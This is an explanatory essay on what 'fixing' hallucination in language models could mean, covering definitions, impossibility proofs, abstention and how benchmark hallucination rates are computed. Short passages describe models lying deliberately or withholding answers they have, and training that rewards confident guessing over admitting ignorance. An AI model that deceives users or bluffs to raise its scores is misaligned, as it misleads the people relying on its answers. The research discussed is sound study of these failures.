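# What would count as fixing hallucination in language models

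## What hallucination means and four ways it could be called fixed

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Sometimes they state falsehoods in the same fluent, confident tone as everything else, which researchers call hallucination. People disagree about whether hallucination can be fixed, largely because they mean different things by "fixed."

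In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, though the name has no word beginning with B. DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong. One real expansion is Production Guild of Great Britain, and "I don't know" or a request for context would also have been reasonable.

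### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure runs over a huge body of text and adjusts the model so that it gives high probability to each next word, given the words before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this procedure labels a sentence true or false. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution. That works well for spelling and matching brackets, which follow regular patterns, but badly for something like a pet's birthday, which follows none. The preprint behind the post, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, describes a test in which an open-source model was asked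 for Adam Kalai's birthday, in day-month format, and only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The model had learned what a birthday looks like, so the format was right every time, but the real date is in autumn.

Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into a useful and (developers hope) honest assistant, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Developers compare versions on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and the scores influence which version they release. Kalai and colleagues identify two separate causes of hallucination in this process. Pretraining creates statistical pressure towards plausible falsehoods even when the training text contains no errors, and most benchmarks then reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Their proofs about pretraining concern base models, so they don't by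 themselves establish what a finished chatbot must do.

### False about the world, or unsupported by the text

Researchers in different fields can disagree about whether the same reply is a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user shows a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may well call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering may not, because it is true.

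The summariser's usage is the older one. Researchers in machine translation used "hallucination" for output that had come loose from the sentence under translation, whatever its truth. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) accordingly keeps two words apart: faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied source, and factuality, which is agreement with the world. As chatbots began answering questions with no source in front of them, the word spread to cover both failures. (Some people go further and call everything a model produces hallucination, a usage that matters mostly in the public quarrel.)

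Liu and colleagues propose that any definition of hallucination must specify a reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for handling conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For the Holmes question, the verdict depends on whether the reference world is the passage or the real world.

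A third candidate for the reference is the model's own training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output inconsistent with either the training data or the input, a definition that by design leaves out truth about the world. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it fits the training data, so it isn't a hallucination under this definition. If a model is instead given a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and is asked where they took place according to the document, answering "Paris" is a hallucination even though the Games were in Paris.

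The term "extrinsic hallucination" has changed meaning, so two papers that report rates of it may have measured different things. In older work, it meant a statement that the supplied source neither supports nor contradicts. Bang and colleagues define it as a statement inconsistent with the training data, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adopts their definition.

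The measured rate of hallucination can depend heavily on whether unsupported claims count or only contradicted ones. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examines systems that retrieve legal passages and then have a model write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). One system built on GPT-5 answered 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The hallucination rate was 36.2% when it included every answer with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or failed to support, and 5.3% when only contradicted claims counted. The gap suggests that most of the offending claims lacked support and few were demonstrably wrong. The two figures need some care, though, because on French-language civil law questions the rate for contradicted claims alone was sometimes higher than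 the broader rate, which couldn't happen if the first count were simply a subset of the second.

The hallucination rate also depends on the unit being counted. Under the same broad definition, that system hallucinated in 36.2% of its answers but in only 5.6% of its individual claims, because an answer contained nine or ten claims on average and one hallucinated claim was enough for the whole answer to count. A hallucination rate is nearly impossible to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is a share of claims, answers or questions.

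Hallucination here means a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, a definition wide enough to cover both main usages. Fabrication is the narrower case in which the model invents something specific, such as a court case, reference, quotation or test result. The PGGB answers are fabrications. A summary that changes "missed expectations" to "exceeded expectations" is also a hallucination, but it isn't a fabrication because it misstates a real fact rather than inventing something new.

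### Errors and lies

Not every wrong output is a hallucination, although researchers draw the line in different places. The Tokyo answer is out of date, and newer data would fix it. Arithmetic and counting errors are harder to classify. Models process text in chunks called tokens, which often span several letters, so they are prone to errors such as counting three Ls in "spell". Kalai and colleagues call such miscounts hallucinations and trace them to a poor representation of the problem. The error does not come from a missing fact about the word. One could just as naturally call it a calculation error and fix it with a counting tool. In the clearest cases of hallucination, the specific claim seems to have no basis at all, neither an old fact nor a faulty calculation.

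Liu and colleagues want to define hallucination more narrowly. If an agent (a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools) has an accurate picture of a web page but chooses a bad plan, they call this a planning error. If it reports clicking a button that the page doesn't contain, it has hallucinated. They also exclude "incentive errors", where a model may register its own uncertainty but training has taught it to sound confident anyway. Excluding these is awkward, since Kalai and colleagues think confident guessing under uncertainty is why hallucination persists. Liu and colleagues' own formal definition also counts any false claim that the user can observe, whatever its cause.

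*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception in language models as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Deception therefore requires a contrary belief and an aim, while hallucination requires neither. For simple factual questions, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the probability of hallucination as one minus the probability of a true answer, and the probability of lying as one minus the probability of a true answer given an intent to lie. A hallucination and a lie can be worded identically, so readers often can't tell them apart from a transcript alone. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" helps when it lacks the answer, but not when it has the answer and an incentive to withhold it.

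### Three outcomes of a question

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain, meaning that it declines to give a specific answer. This is a simplification, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because it has no proper place for hedged answers such as "I would guess". For example, ChatGPT's reply about PGGB noted that the letters can stand for different things, then gave an invented expansion as the answer. A grader would reasonably mark the reply wrong, because the caveat didn't indicate that the expansion itself was doubtful.

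Now take an invented case. A lawyer asks a legal assistant, built on a language model, for ten precedents that support an argument. The list comes back with eight real cases, one invented case with a plausible name and citation, and one entry marked "not sure". Treating each entry as a question, there are eight correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, and several quantities follow:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
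|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct, of all entries) | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| Coverage (answered, of all entries) | 9 / 10 | 90% |
| Hallucination rate, of all entries | 1 / 10 | 10% |
| Hallucination rate, of answered entries | 1 / 9 | about 11% |
| Hallucination rate, of whole lists | 1 / 1 | 100% |

Accuracy scores "not sure" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing instead can raise the assistant's score but can't lower it. If the assistant had guessed correctly, its accuracy would have risen to 90%. If it had guessed wrong, its accuracy would have stayed at 80%, but the lawyer would have received two invented cases.

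### Four criteria, one list

Someone who claims that hallucination has or hasn't been fixed could be relying on any of four criteria.

- No fabrication at all. The system never presents an invented case, quotation or other specific as fact, whatever the question. One counterexample is enough to fail it.
- An error rate low enough for the task. Wrong answers may occur, so long as they stay below a limit that depends on what an error costs. Anyone who claims to meet it needs a measurement on questions like the real ones.
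- Reliable abstention. The system answers when it is likely enough to be right and declines otherwise. It can fail by answering too readily, and also by declining questions that it could have answered.
- Outputs that a reader can check. Each claim comes with something other than the model's own assurance, such as a source, a test or a formal proof, against which a person or a program can check it. Errors may remain, provided that checking exposes them before anyone relies on them.

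By the no-fabrication criterion the legal assistant has failed, and the eight good cases don't enter into it. (Several proofs purport to show that no language model could pass, under assumptions that need examining.)

Whether the error rate is low enough depends on what the lawyer does next. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator, and the harm varies within one law office too. One bad entry in ten may be tolerable in a first list of leads that somebody will read through anyway. It is not tolerable in a court filing, because courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot made up. A single list is also weak evidence of the long-run rate. If the entries were independent draws, one invented entry out of ten would be compatible (at the usual 95% confidence) with a rate anywhere from under 1% to over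 40%.

Judged by abstention, the result is mixed but mostly bad. The assistant was right to say "not sure" if it had no good grounds for an answer, but if it was holding back a usable case, the answer was a small loss. It should also have marked the invented precedent "not sure". Flagging only some of the doubtful entries may even do harm, because a lawyer who sees one flagged may assume the other nine were checked.

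The list does best on checking. If every case comes with a citation, the lawyer can look up all nine in a database and find that one is missing. This catches invented cases, but a real case can still be the wrong authority. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools and counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supports a proposition. In one example, LexisNexis's tool relied on the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, an abortion case that a lookup would find but that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. LexisNexis was at the time advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which could be true of the links even if the law in the answer was wrong. So the eight real precedents pass this check only if the lawyer reads them, or at least has a tool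 that reports what they held and whether they are still good law.

Other lists would pass and fail different tests. An assistant that returns one real case and nine entries marked "not sure" has fabricated nothing, and its error rate is zero. It still fails on abstention if the other nine cases could have been found, and the lawyer will stop using it. An accurate summary of what ten courts held, with no case names, also contains no errors, but the lawyer can't check it without redoing the research. Or suppose the model invents two cases out of ten, and a program checks every citation against a court database and removes both before the lawyer sees the list. The lawyer receives eight real cases and no invented ones, even though this model fabricated twice as often as the original one.

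## Zero fabrication and the proofs that it is impossible

Several papers claim to prove that no language model can meet the no-fabrication criterion. The mathematics is mostly correct, but the proofs use different assumptions and different definitions of hallucination. They also differ on whether a system that says "I don't know" has failed.

### A world that contradicts the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the best-known proof. It treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that accepts any string of text, always finishes, and returns another string. The proof assumes nothing else about the model, so it applies to every architecture, training method and prompt. A "formal world" is a function f that assigns exactly one correct output, f(s), to each input s. The model trains on a growing stream of correct pairs (s, f(s)). It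 hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f(s) for at least one input. This definition is much broader than fabrication, because it also counts wrong sums and true answers worded differently from f(s).

The proof is a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. First list every model in some large family, at every stage of its training, as state 0, state 1, state 2 and so on. (All models whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length fit on such a list, and Xu and colleagues count every existing model among them.) Then list every possible input as question 0, question 1, question 2 and so on, and write each state's answers in a row. Finally, define the correct answer to each question so that it contradicts the state with the same number. With made-up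 numbers as answers, a corner of the table could look like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 answers | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| State 1 answers | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| State 2 answers | 9 | 3 | **5** |
| "Correct" answer | 5 | 2 | 6 |

State 0 is wrong about question 0, state 1 about question 1, and so on. Every state on the list therefore makes at least one error. To get infinitely many errors from each state, Xu and colleagues make the correct answer to question i differ from the answers of all the states from 0 to i. The correct answer to question 2, for instance, could not be 4, 2 or 5. State k then gets question k and every later question wrong. Any single computable model, however slow, and its stages of training also form a list, so there is a world in which that model makes infinitely many errors.

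They conclude from this that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because the formal world is part of the real one. Others have adopted this conclusion. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats the theorem as a reason to aim for reducing and managing hallucination rather than eliminating it.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the formal world to the real one. For every model, the theorem constructs a world, dependent on that model, in which the model makes mistakes. Some other program makes no mistakes in that world, because f is computable and a program for f gets everything right. Real-world facts don't change in response to a chatbot's answers. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a version in which every computable model makes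 mistakes in the same world. But the correct answers in that world can't be computable, since a program that produced them would be one of those models.

Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, abstaining can count as hallucinating, because "I don't know" is one more string and a world can make it the wrong answer. In their discussion, however, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that once a model answers any question outside its training data, some formal world makes that answer wrong. Read this way, the theorem amounts to the claim that an answer the model wasn't taught could have been false if the facts had been different. That is true, as it is of people's answers, but it doesn't mean the answer is false. They also exempt models that consult a database or a search engine from their result for computable models, because such models learn about f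 from something other than training pairs. They call it an open problem whether such help scales to real tasks.

### Infinitely many errors, almost no probability

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu, who had no part in the earlier paper, agrees with its conclusion but rejects its proof. He objects that not every error is a hallucination, and that some errors come from a shifting external standard. He imagines a tester who asks for 1 + 1, rejects the answer 2 in favour of 3, retrains the model to say 3, and then insists on 4. Later the tester rejects "I don't know" as well. No learner could satisfy such a tester, and the learner would hardly be to blame for failing.

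He also points out that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and a large enough training set could in principle contain them all. This is correct but impractical, since even an alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters. His objection to assuming a single correct answer matters more in practice. Most questions have many acceptable answers, and he doesn't think "I don't know" should automatically count as wrong.

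Suzuki and colleagues partly fix this by giving each question a set of acceptable outputs, but their impossibility proof still uses a world where each question has only one. The proof needs some such restriction, because if "I don't know" were acceptable for every question, a program that always printed it would never hallucinate and the theorem would be false.

Their main point is that a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still have a tiny hallucination probability, which they define as the chance that its output is unacceptable when the question comes from some fixed distribution. Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model is wrong on every question from number 11 onwards, users run into an error only about once in 1,024 questions.

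Suzuki and colleagues then prove that some training procedure brings the hallucination probability below any chosen level, for any world and any distribution of questions, given enough correct training data. Their deliberately crude procedure, the Rote Memorizer, stores every question and answer in the training data, returns the stored answer when a question recurs, and returns a blank otherwise. Questions beyond some length are so rare that errors on them barely affect the hallucination probability. With enough data, nearly every shorter question that users are likely to ask will have appeared in training.

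The amount of data needed, however, grows exponentially with that length. They also prove that, without further assumptions about language, every method needs exponentially much data in the worst case. They say they don't intend the Memorizer as a practical method, and conclude that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm, because the diagonal argument can't account for it. That seems right as a reply to the diagonal argument, but as a guarantee about real systems it depends on the strong assumptions that the training answers are acceptable and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

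A negligible probability also isn't zero, so a defender of the no-fabrication criterion can accept the whole result and still fail the model over one counterexample. The Rote Memorizer does pass if its blank counts as an abstention, because it then never gives a wrong answer, however little data it has. More data only raises its coverage.

### Questions that no program can settle

A related argument, also fundamentally a diagonal one, starts from known limits of computation. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. Kurt Gödel had shown a few years earlier that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. According to Suzuki and colleagues,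 Banerjee and colleagues used the halting problem to construct a case of unavoidable hallucination, in a paper whose title includes the claim that language models "will always hallucinate".

The argument works if a system must answer yes or no. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, treats this case as standard theory. When no program can decide a family of yes-or-no questions, any program that answers all of them gets at least one wrong. But a system that can give other answers can avoid this error. Suzuki and colleagues' example is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. A model asked whether it is true can correctly reply that those axioms don't settle it. Bowen Xu makes a similar reply about problems that have no solution, are too hard to compute,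 or exceed the available resources. People can't solve those problems either, but they can say that they can't.

Undecidability doesn't make fabrication inevitable, because a system can decline to answer. But declining makes a system less useful, and one that declines every question is useless. No program can identify exactly which questions to decline, so Imamura asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong.

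He considers a system that always outputs Yes, No or Abstain. It is sound if its Yes and No answers are never wrong, and it covers a set of questions if it never abstains on them. The proof uses two sets of statements. Set A contains those that a standard formal theory of arithmetic proves, and set B contains those that it refutes. A program can list either set by working through all possible proofs. But a classical result shows that the sets are computably inseparable, meaning no program that always halts can sort statements so that all of A land on one side and all of B on the other. A sound system that covered both sets would do this sorting, because it would answer Yes to every statement in A and No to every statement in B. So no computable system can be sound and cover both.

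Every statement in A or B has a proof or a refutation, so the system must abstain on some questions with a findable answer, as well as on the undecidable ones. A program without a deadline could search until it found a proof or a refutation and then answer, but on an undecidable statement it would search forever. The system misses some findable answers because it has to stop at some point without knowing whether a longer search would find one.

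The model must also abstain on infinitely many answerable questions. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add the missing answers by hand and get a complete sorting. But an infinite set of questions can still have a small total probability. Imamura's result is a worst-case one that gives no rate of abstention, and the lost questions could be ones that nobody asks.

### Facts that appear only once

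None of this explains why a chatbot makes up a birthday. A birthday isn't hard to compute, but the model may never have seen it. The statistical argument deals with facts like these. An early version, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), left out users' prompts and abstention. A later version by Kalai and colleagues includes both.

Their idea is that producing valid text is in a sense harder than recognising it. Suppose that every plausible text is either valid or an error, and that the training text contains no errors. Set a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random, and for each item ask, "Is this output valid?" Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to each text. Let it judge a text valid when that probability is above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues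 prove that

err ≥ 2 · err(is-it-valid) − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the probability that the base model's own output is an error.
- err(is-it-valid) is the share of test items that the model misjudges.
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of errors.
- δ is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold 1/|E| and the share of the training distribution that lies above it.

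To see where the factor of 2 comes from, suppose the model gives some error a probability above 1/|E|. That error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), and in the model's output at least twice as often. Next, suppose some valid texts fall below the threshold. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them below the threshold and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

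A base model that has learned the format of a birthday but nobody's actual date gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. Used as a classifier, the model therefore labels every birthday statement invalid. This label is correct for all the errors and wrong for all the valid statements, so err(is-it-valid) is one half. Nothing lies above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound comes to 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

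Real models have seen many birthdays, and the singleton rate gives an estimate of how many they have missed. It is the share of training examples that state a fact appearing only once. The estimate goes back to Turing. If 1,000 mentions of birthdays include 200 people who come up exactly once, the chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is roughly 200 in 1,000, or 20%. In Kalai and colleagues' theorem, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random so that no pattern helps, and the training text either gives that answer or abstains. With at least 99% probability, any training method then yields a model for which

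err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a δ of zero, the floor is about 8% with one million examples, about 18% with 100 million, and about 19.3% with ten billion. The rule of thumb that 20% singletons give at least about 20% errors therefore needs a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient method exists whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate, so for large N the floor is near what a calibrated model can achieve.

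The errors in the theorem come from questions about people who never appeared in the training data. The proof uses the facts that appeared once to estimate how often such questions will come up. This does not mean that models get the one-off facts wrong, since a model can memorise a birthday it has seen once.

Country capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is near zero, the floor on hallucination disappears, and models seldom get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to be mentioned several times, on personal pages, on CVs and in other papers, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model could be the cause, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

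"Why Language Models Hallucinate" illustrates poor models with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" from the same two words, "out of". If the two prompts are equally common and the choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

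The bound also has to hold for a model that always answers "I don't know", which never errs. Suppose 5% of the training text consists of such abstentions. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, so all of its output lies above the threshold, compared with only 5% of the training distribution, and δ is 0.95. Valid texts make up half the test, and the model misclassifies the 95% of them that aren't abstentions, so err(is-it-valid) is 0.475. Since 2 × 0.475 − 0.95 = 0, the bound permits an error rate of zero.

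A model can therefore avoid errors by accepting a large δ, but pretraining pushes δ down. Training minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. If δ were far from zero, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down together would lower that average, and training would tend to make this change in a flexible enough model.

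Post-training has other aims, so the pressure need not continue. The OpenAI preprint states that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models" and gives an easy counterexample, a program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. The program gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to anything else. Kalai and colleagues write that post-trained models should not hallucinate and "hence should be poorly calibrated". The hallucinations that remain in finished chatbots then need a separate explanation, which the researchers look for in how developers score models.

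δ is a narrow measure of calibration, so a large δ isn't necessarily a defect. It compares the model's output with its training text at one threshold, and even a model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero. Calibration usually means that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, and a model can achieve that with a large δ. The two senses can be close, though, as on multiple-choice questions where the only outputs are A, B, C and D. Histograms reproduced in the preprint show that GPT-4's probabilities on such questions matched correctness well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards, so post-training removed some useful calibration.

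### When the questions keep changing

Bowen Xu's own argument that hallucination is inevitable is about generalisation. Guarantees like the Rote Memorizer's hold when future questions resemble past ones, which he calls the Closed World assumption. Under his Open World assumption, a system faces unbounded space, time and tasks, and nothing ensures that what it has learned will stay true. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that gets its food at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until one day it is slaughtered.

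He doesn't count every resulting error as hallucination. If a model names Chang'an as the capital of China, he attributes the error to out-of-date knowledge. False memorisation, where the output contradicts a fact in the training data, does count, but developers can in principle correct it because the data are finite. He considers hallucination inevitable when it comes from false generalisation, where the model extends its experience to a new case and gets it wrong. He argues that a second model added to detect errors would have the same problem, because it would also have to judge cases unlike any it has seen.

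He also doesn't accept abstention as a full answer. Someone who tells a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x doesn't want to hear "I don't know" when they ask for 1 × 2. That's fair, but the example partly undermines his point, because the answer follows from the two given facts in a couple of steps, which a system could check before replying. A system that answers whatever it can look up or derive, and declines the rest, does much more than recite what it has memorised.

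He does establish that anyone who generalises to an unpredictable world may turn out to be wrong, and that nobody can rule this out in advance. This doesn't show that a particular system will err, or how often. He accepts that in restricted domains developers can often make hallucinations rare or negligible. The OpenAI preprint summarises similar theorems, which show that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or fails to produce the full range of valid ones. Here too, a system can avoid errors by producing a narrower range of outputs.

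### What zero could still mean

The proofs leave room for zero fabrication in a system that answers fewer questions. One way to get it is to close the domain. The program with a database and a calculator never fabricates, provided that its entries are right, although few people would want to talk to it for long. Much richer closed domains exist. Imamura points to Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, for which an algorithm can settle every statement. Xu and colleagues list the same theory among the problems on which models are bound to hallucinate, because the running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. The two claims are compatible once the system may abstain. It can run the algorithm, answer if the algorithm finishes, and decline if time runs out. It will then never be wrong, but it will cover only statements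 that it can settle in time. (Imamura adds that the existence of an algorithm tells us nothing about whether a deployed language model will give the right answers.)

Defining a closed domain requires as much care about its boundary as about its contents. A simple program can tell whether "3 + 8" is a well-formed sum, but when questions arrive in ordinary language, a language model usually has to work out which entry the user means. The OpenAI preprint gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Such a reply could misread the question even if every sentence in it came from a correct database. It is therefore hard to assess a claim of zero fabrication in a closed domain without a description of what the domain contains and how the system decides that a question falls inside it.

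The other way is to pick one kind of fabrication that a program can check for. The filter that removed invented cases from the lawyer's list can guarantee that every citation is in the court database, because the database is finite and looking up a citation is easy. The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, since Xu and colleagues exempt systems that draw on outside knowledge. But as with LexisNexis's linked citations, the guarantee covers only whether the case exists. The filter will also delete a genuine but unpublished decision if the database omits it.

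## An error rate low enough for the task

Most users put up with some errors, so in practice they ask whether a system makes few enough for the task. The measured error rate depends on which questions the testers ask, how they split answers into claims, who judges the claims, and what total they divide the errors by.

### How testers arrive at a rate

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a deliberately difficult test with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, which a model is less likely to know in detail, and half from papers with more than 1,000. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. The model under test was instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

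Because a long answer contains many claims, the researchers checked claims individually. Another model extracted them, and the researchers sampled five from each answer. An automatic judge searched the web, opened the cited pages or PDFs where it could, and checked whether the source existed and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The citation was correct, but the paper doesn't support the claim, because SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

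For programming, the judge read each answer as a whole, because a function that looks invented may be defined earlier in the answer. The judge counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any invented package, function or installation command. Fan and colleagues' average for each model therefore combines the share of hallucinated claims in the other three subjects with the share of hallucinated answers in programming.

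Judges make mistakes too. On more than 120 claims from ten answers, the automatic judge agreed with the consensus of two postgraduate students 97.0% of the time about the reference, and 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. Disagreement on this scale has little effect on the conclusion when half of a model's claims are false, but it can account for most of the measured error rate when errors are rare. Suppose that 1% of a system's claims are false, and that a judge catches 90% of these but also rejects 5% of the true claims. The measured error rate will be almost 6%, and most of the claims counted as false will be true.

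Mistakes in the answer key also limit how low an error rate a benchmark can measure. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that SimpleQA's own error rate is about 3%, so a SimpleQA score can't show that a model's error rate is 1%.

### Three totals to divide by

The choice of total for an error rate is a matter of simple arithmetic, but it causes a lot of confusion. In 2025 OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its models, which are now well out of date but still illustrate the arithmetic. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%.

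| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26 / 100 = 26% | 75 / 100 = 75% |
| questions attempted | 26 / 48 = 54% | 75 / 99 = 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 26 / 78 = 33% | 75 / 76 = 99% |

OpenAI measures hallucination as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. This is useful to someone who runs a service and wants to know how many wrong answers it will give. A user judging a single answer needs the share of attempted answers that are wrong, because the questions the model declined don't help. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answers a SimpleQA question, its answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Dividing wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly shows how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, which o4-mini almost never admitted.

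Dividing by that last total can make a model's error rate rise when the model improves. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 40 questions out of 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 30 out of 60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, users get 20 more right answers and the same number of wrong ones, but the rate rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%.

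### Rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses this total in AA-Omniscience, the test behind much of the press coverage of hallucination in 2026. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers. GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative publications. Models answer from memory, without a search tool, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Then

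hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. In April 2026, its *AA-Omniscience* page showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a then-record accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on 37% of all questions. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 6%, so its hallucination rate was 37/43, or 86%.

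It is easy to misuse a figure like this. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* divides 86% by 57% and concludes that GPT-5.5 gives 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one. But the two percentages have different totals. With 37 wrong answers to 57 right ones, the ratio is about 0.65. The article also gives two competitors an accuracy of about 57%, which doesn't fit their net scores of 26 and 33. Working back from those net scores and the article's hallucination rates gives roughly the following:

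| Model | Right, of all | Wrong, of all | Declined or partial, of all | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than Claude Opus 4.7 but nearly twice as many wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks the best of the three for many purposes because it was right almost as often as GPT-5.5 and wrong much less often, though its hallucination rate is higher than Claude's.

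A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. Jackson and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lower rates in their comparison. That rate is a share of the 84% of questions it didn't get right, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly. In September 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to.

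In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of the test without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. At the start of November, the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon also had the highest net score, 54, which implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. That is a large improvement on GPT-5.5's results in April, even though the questions had probably become harder.

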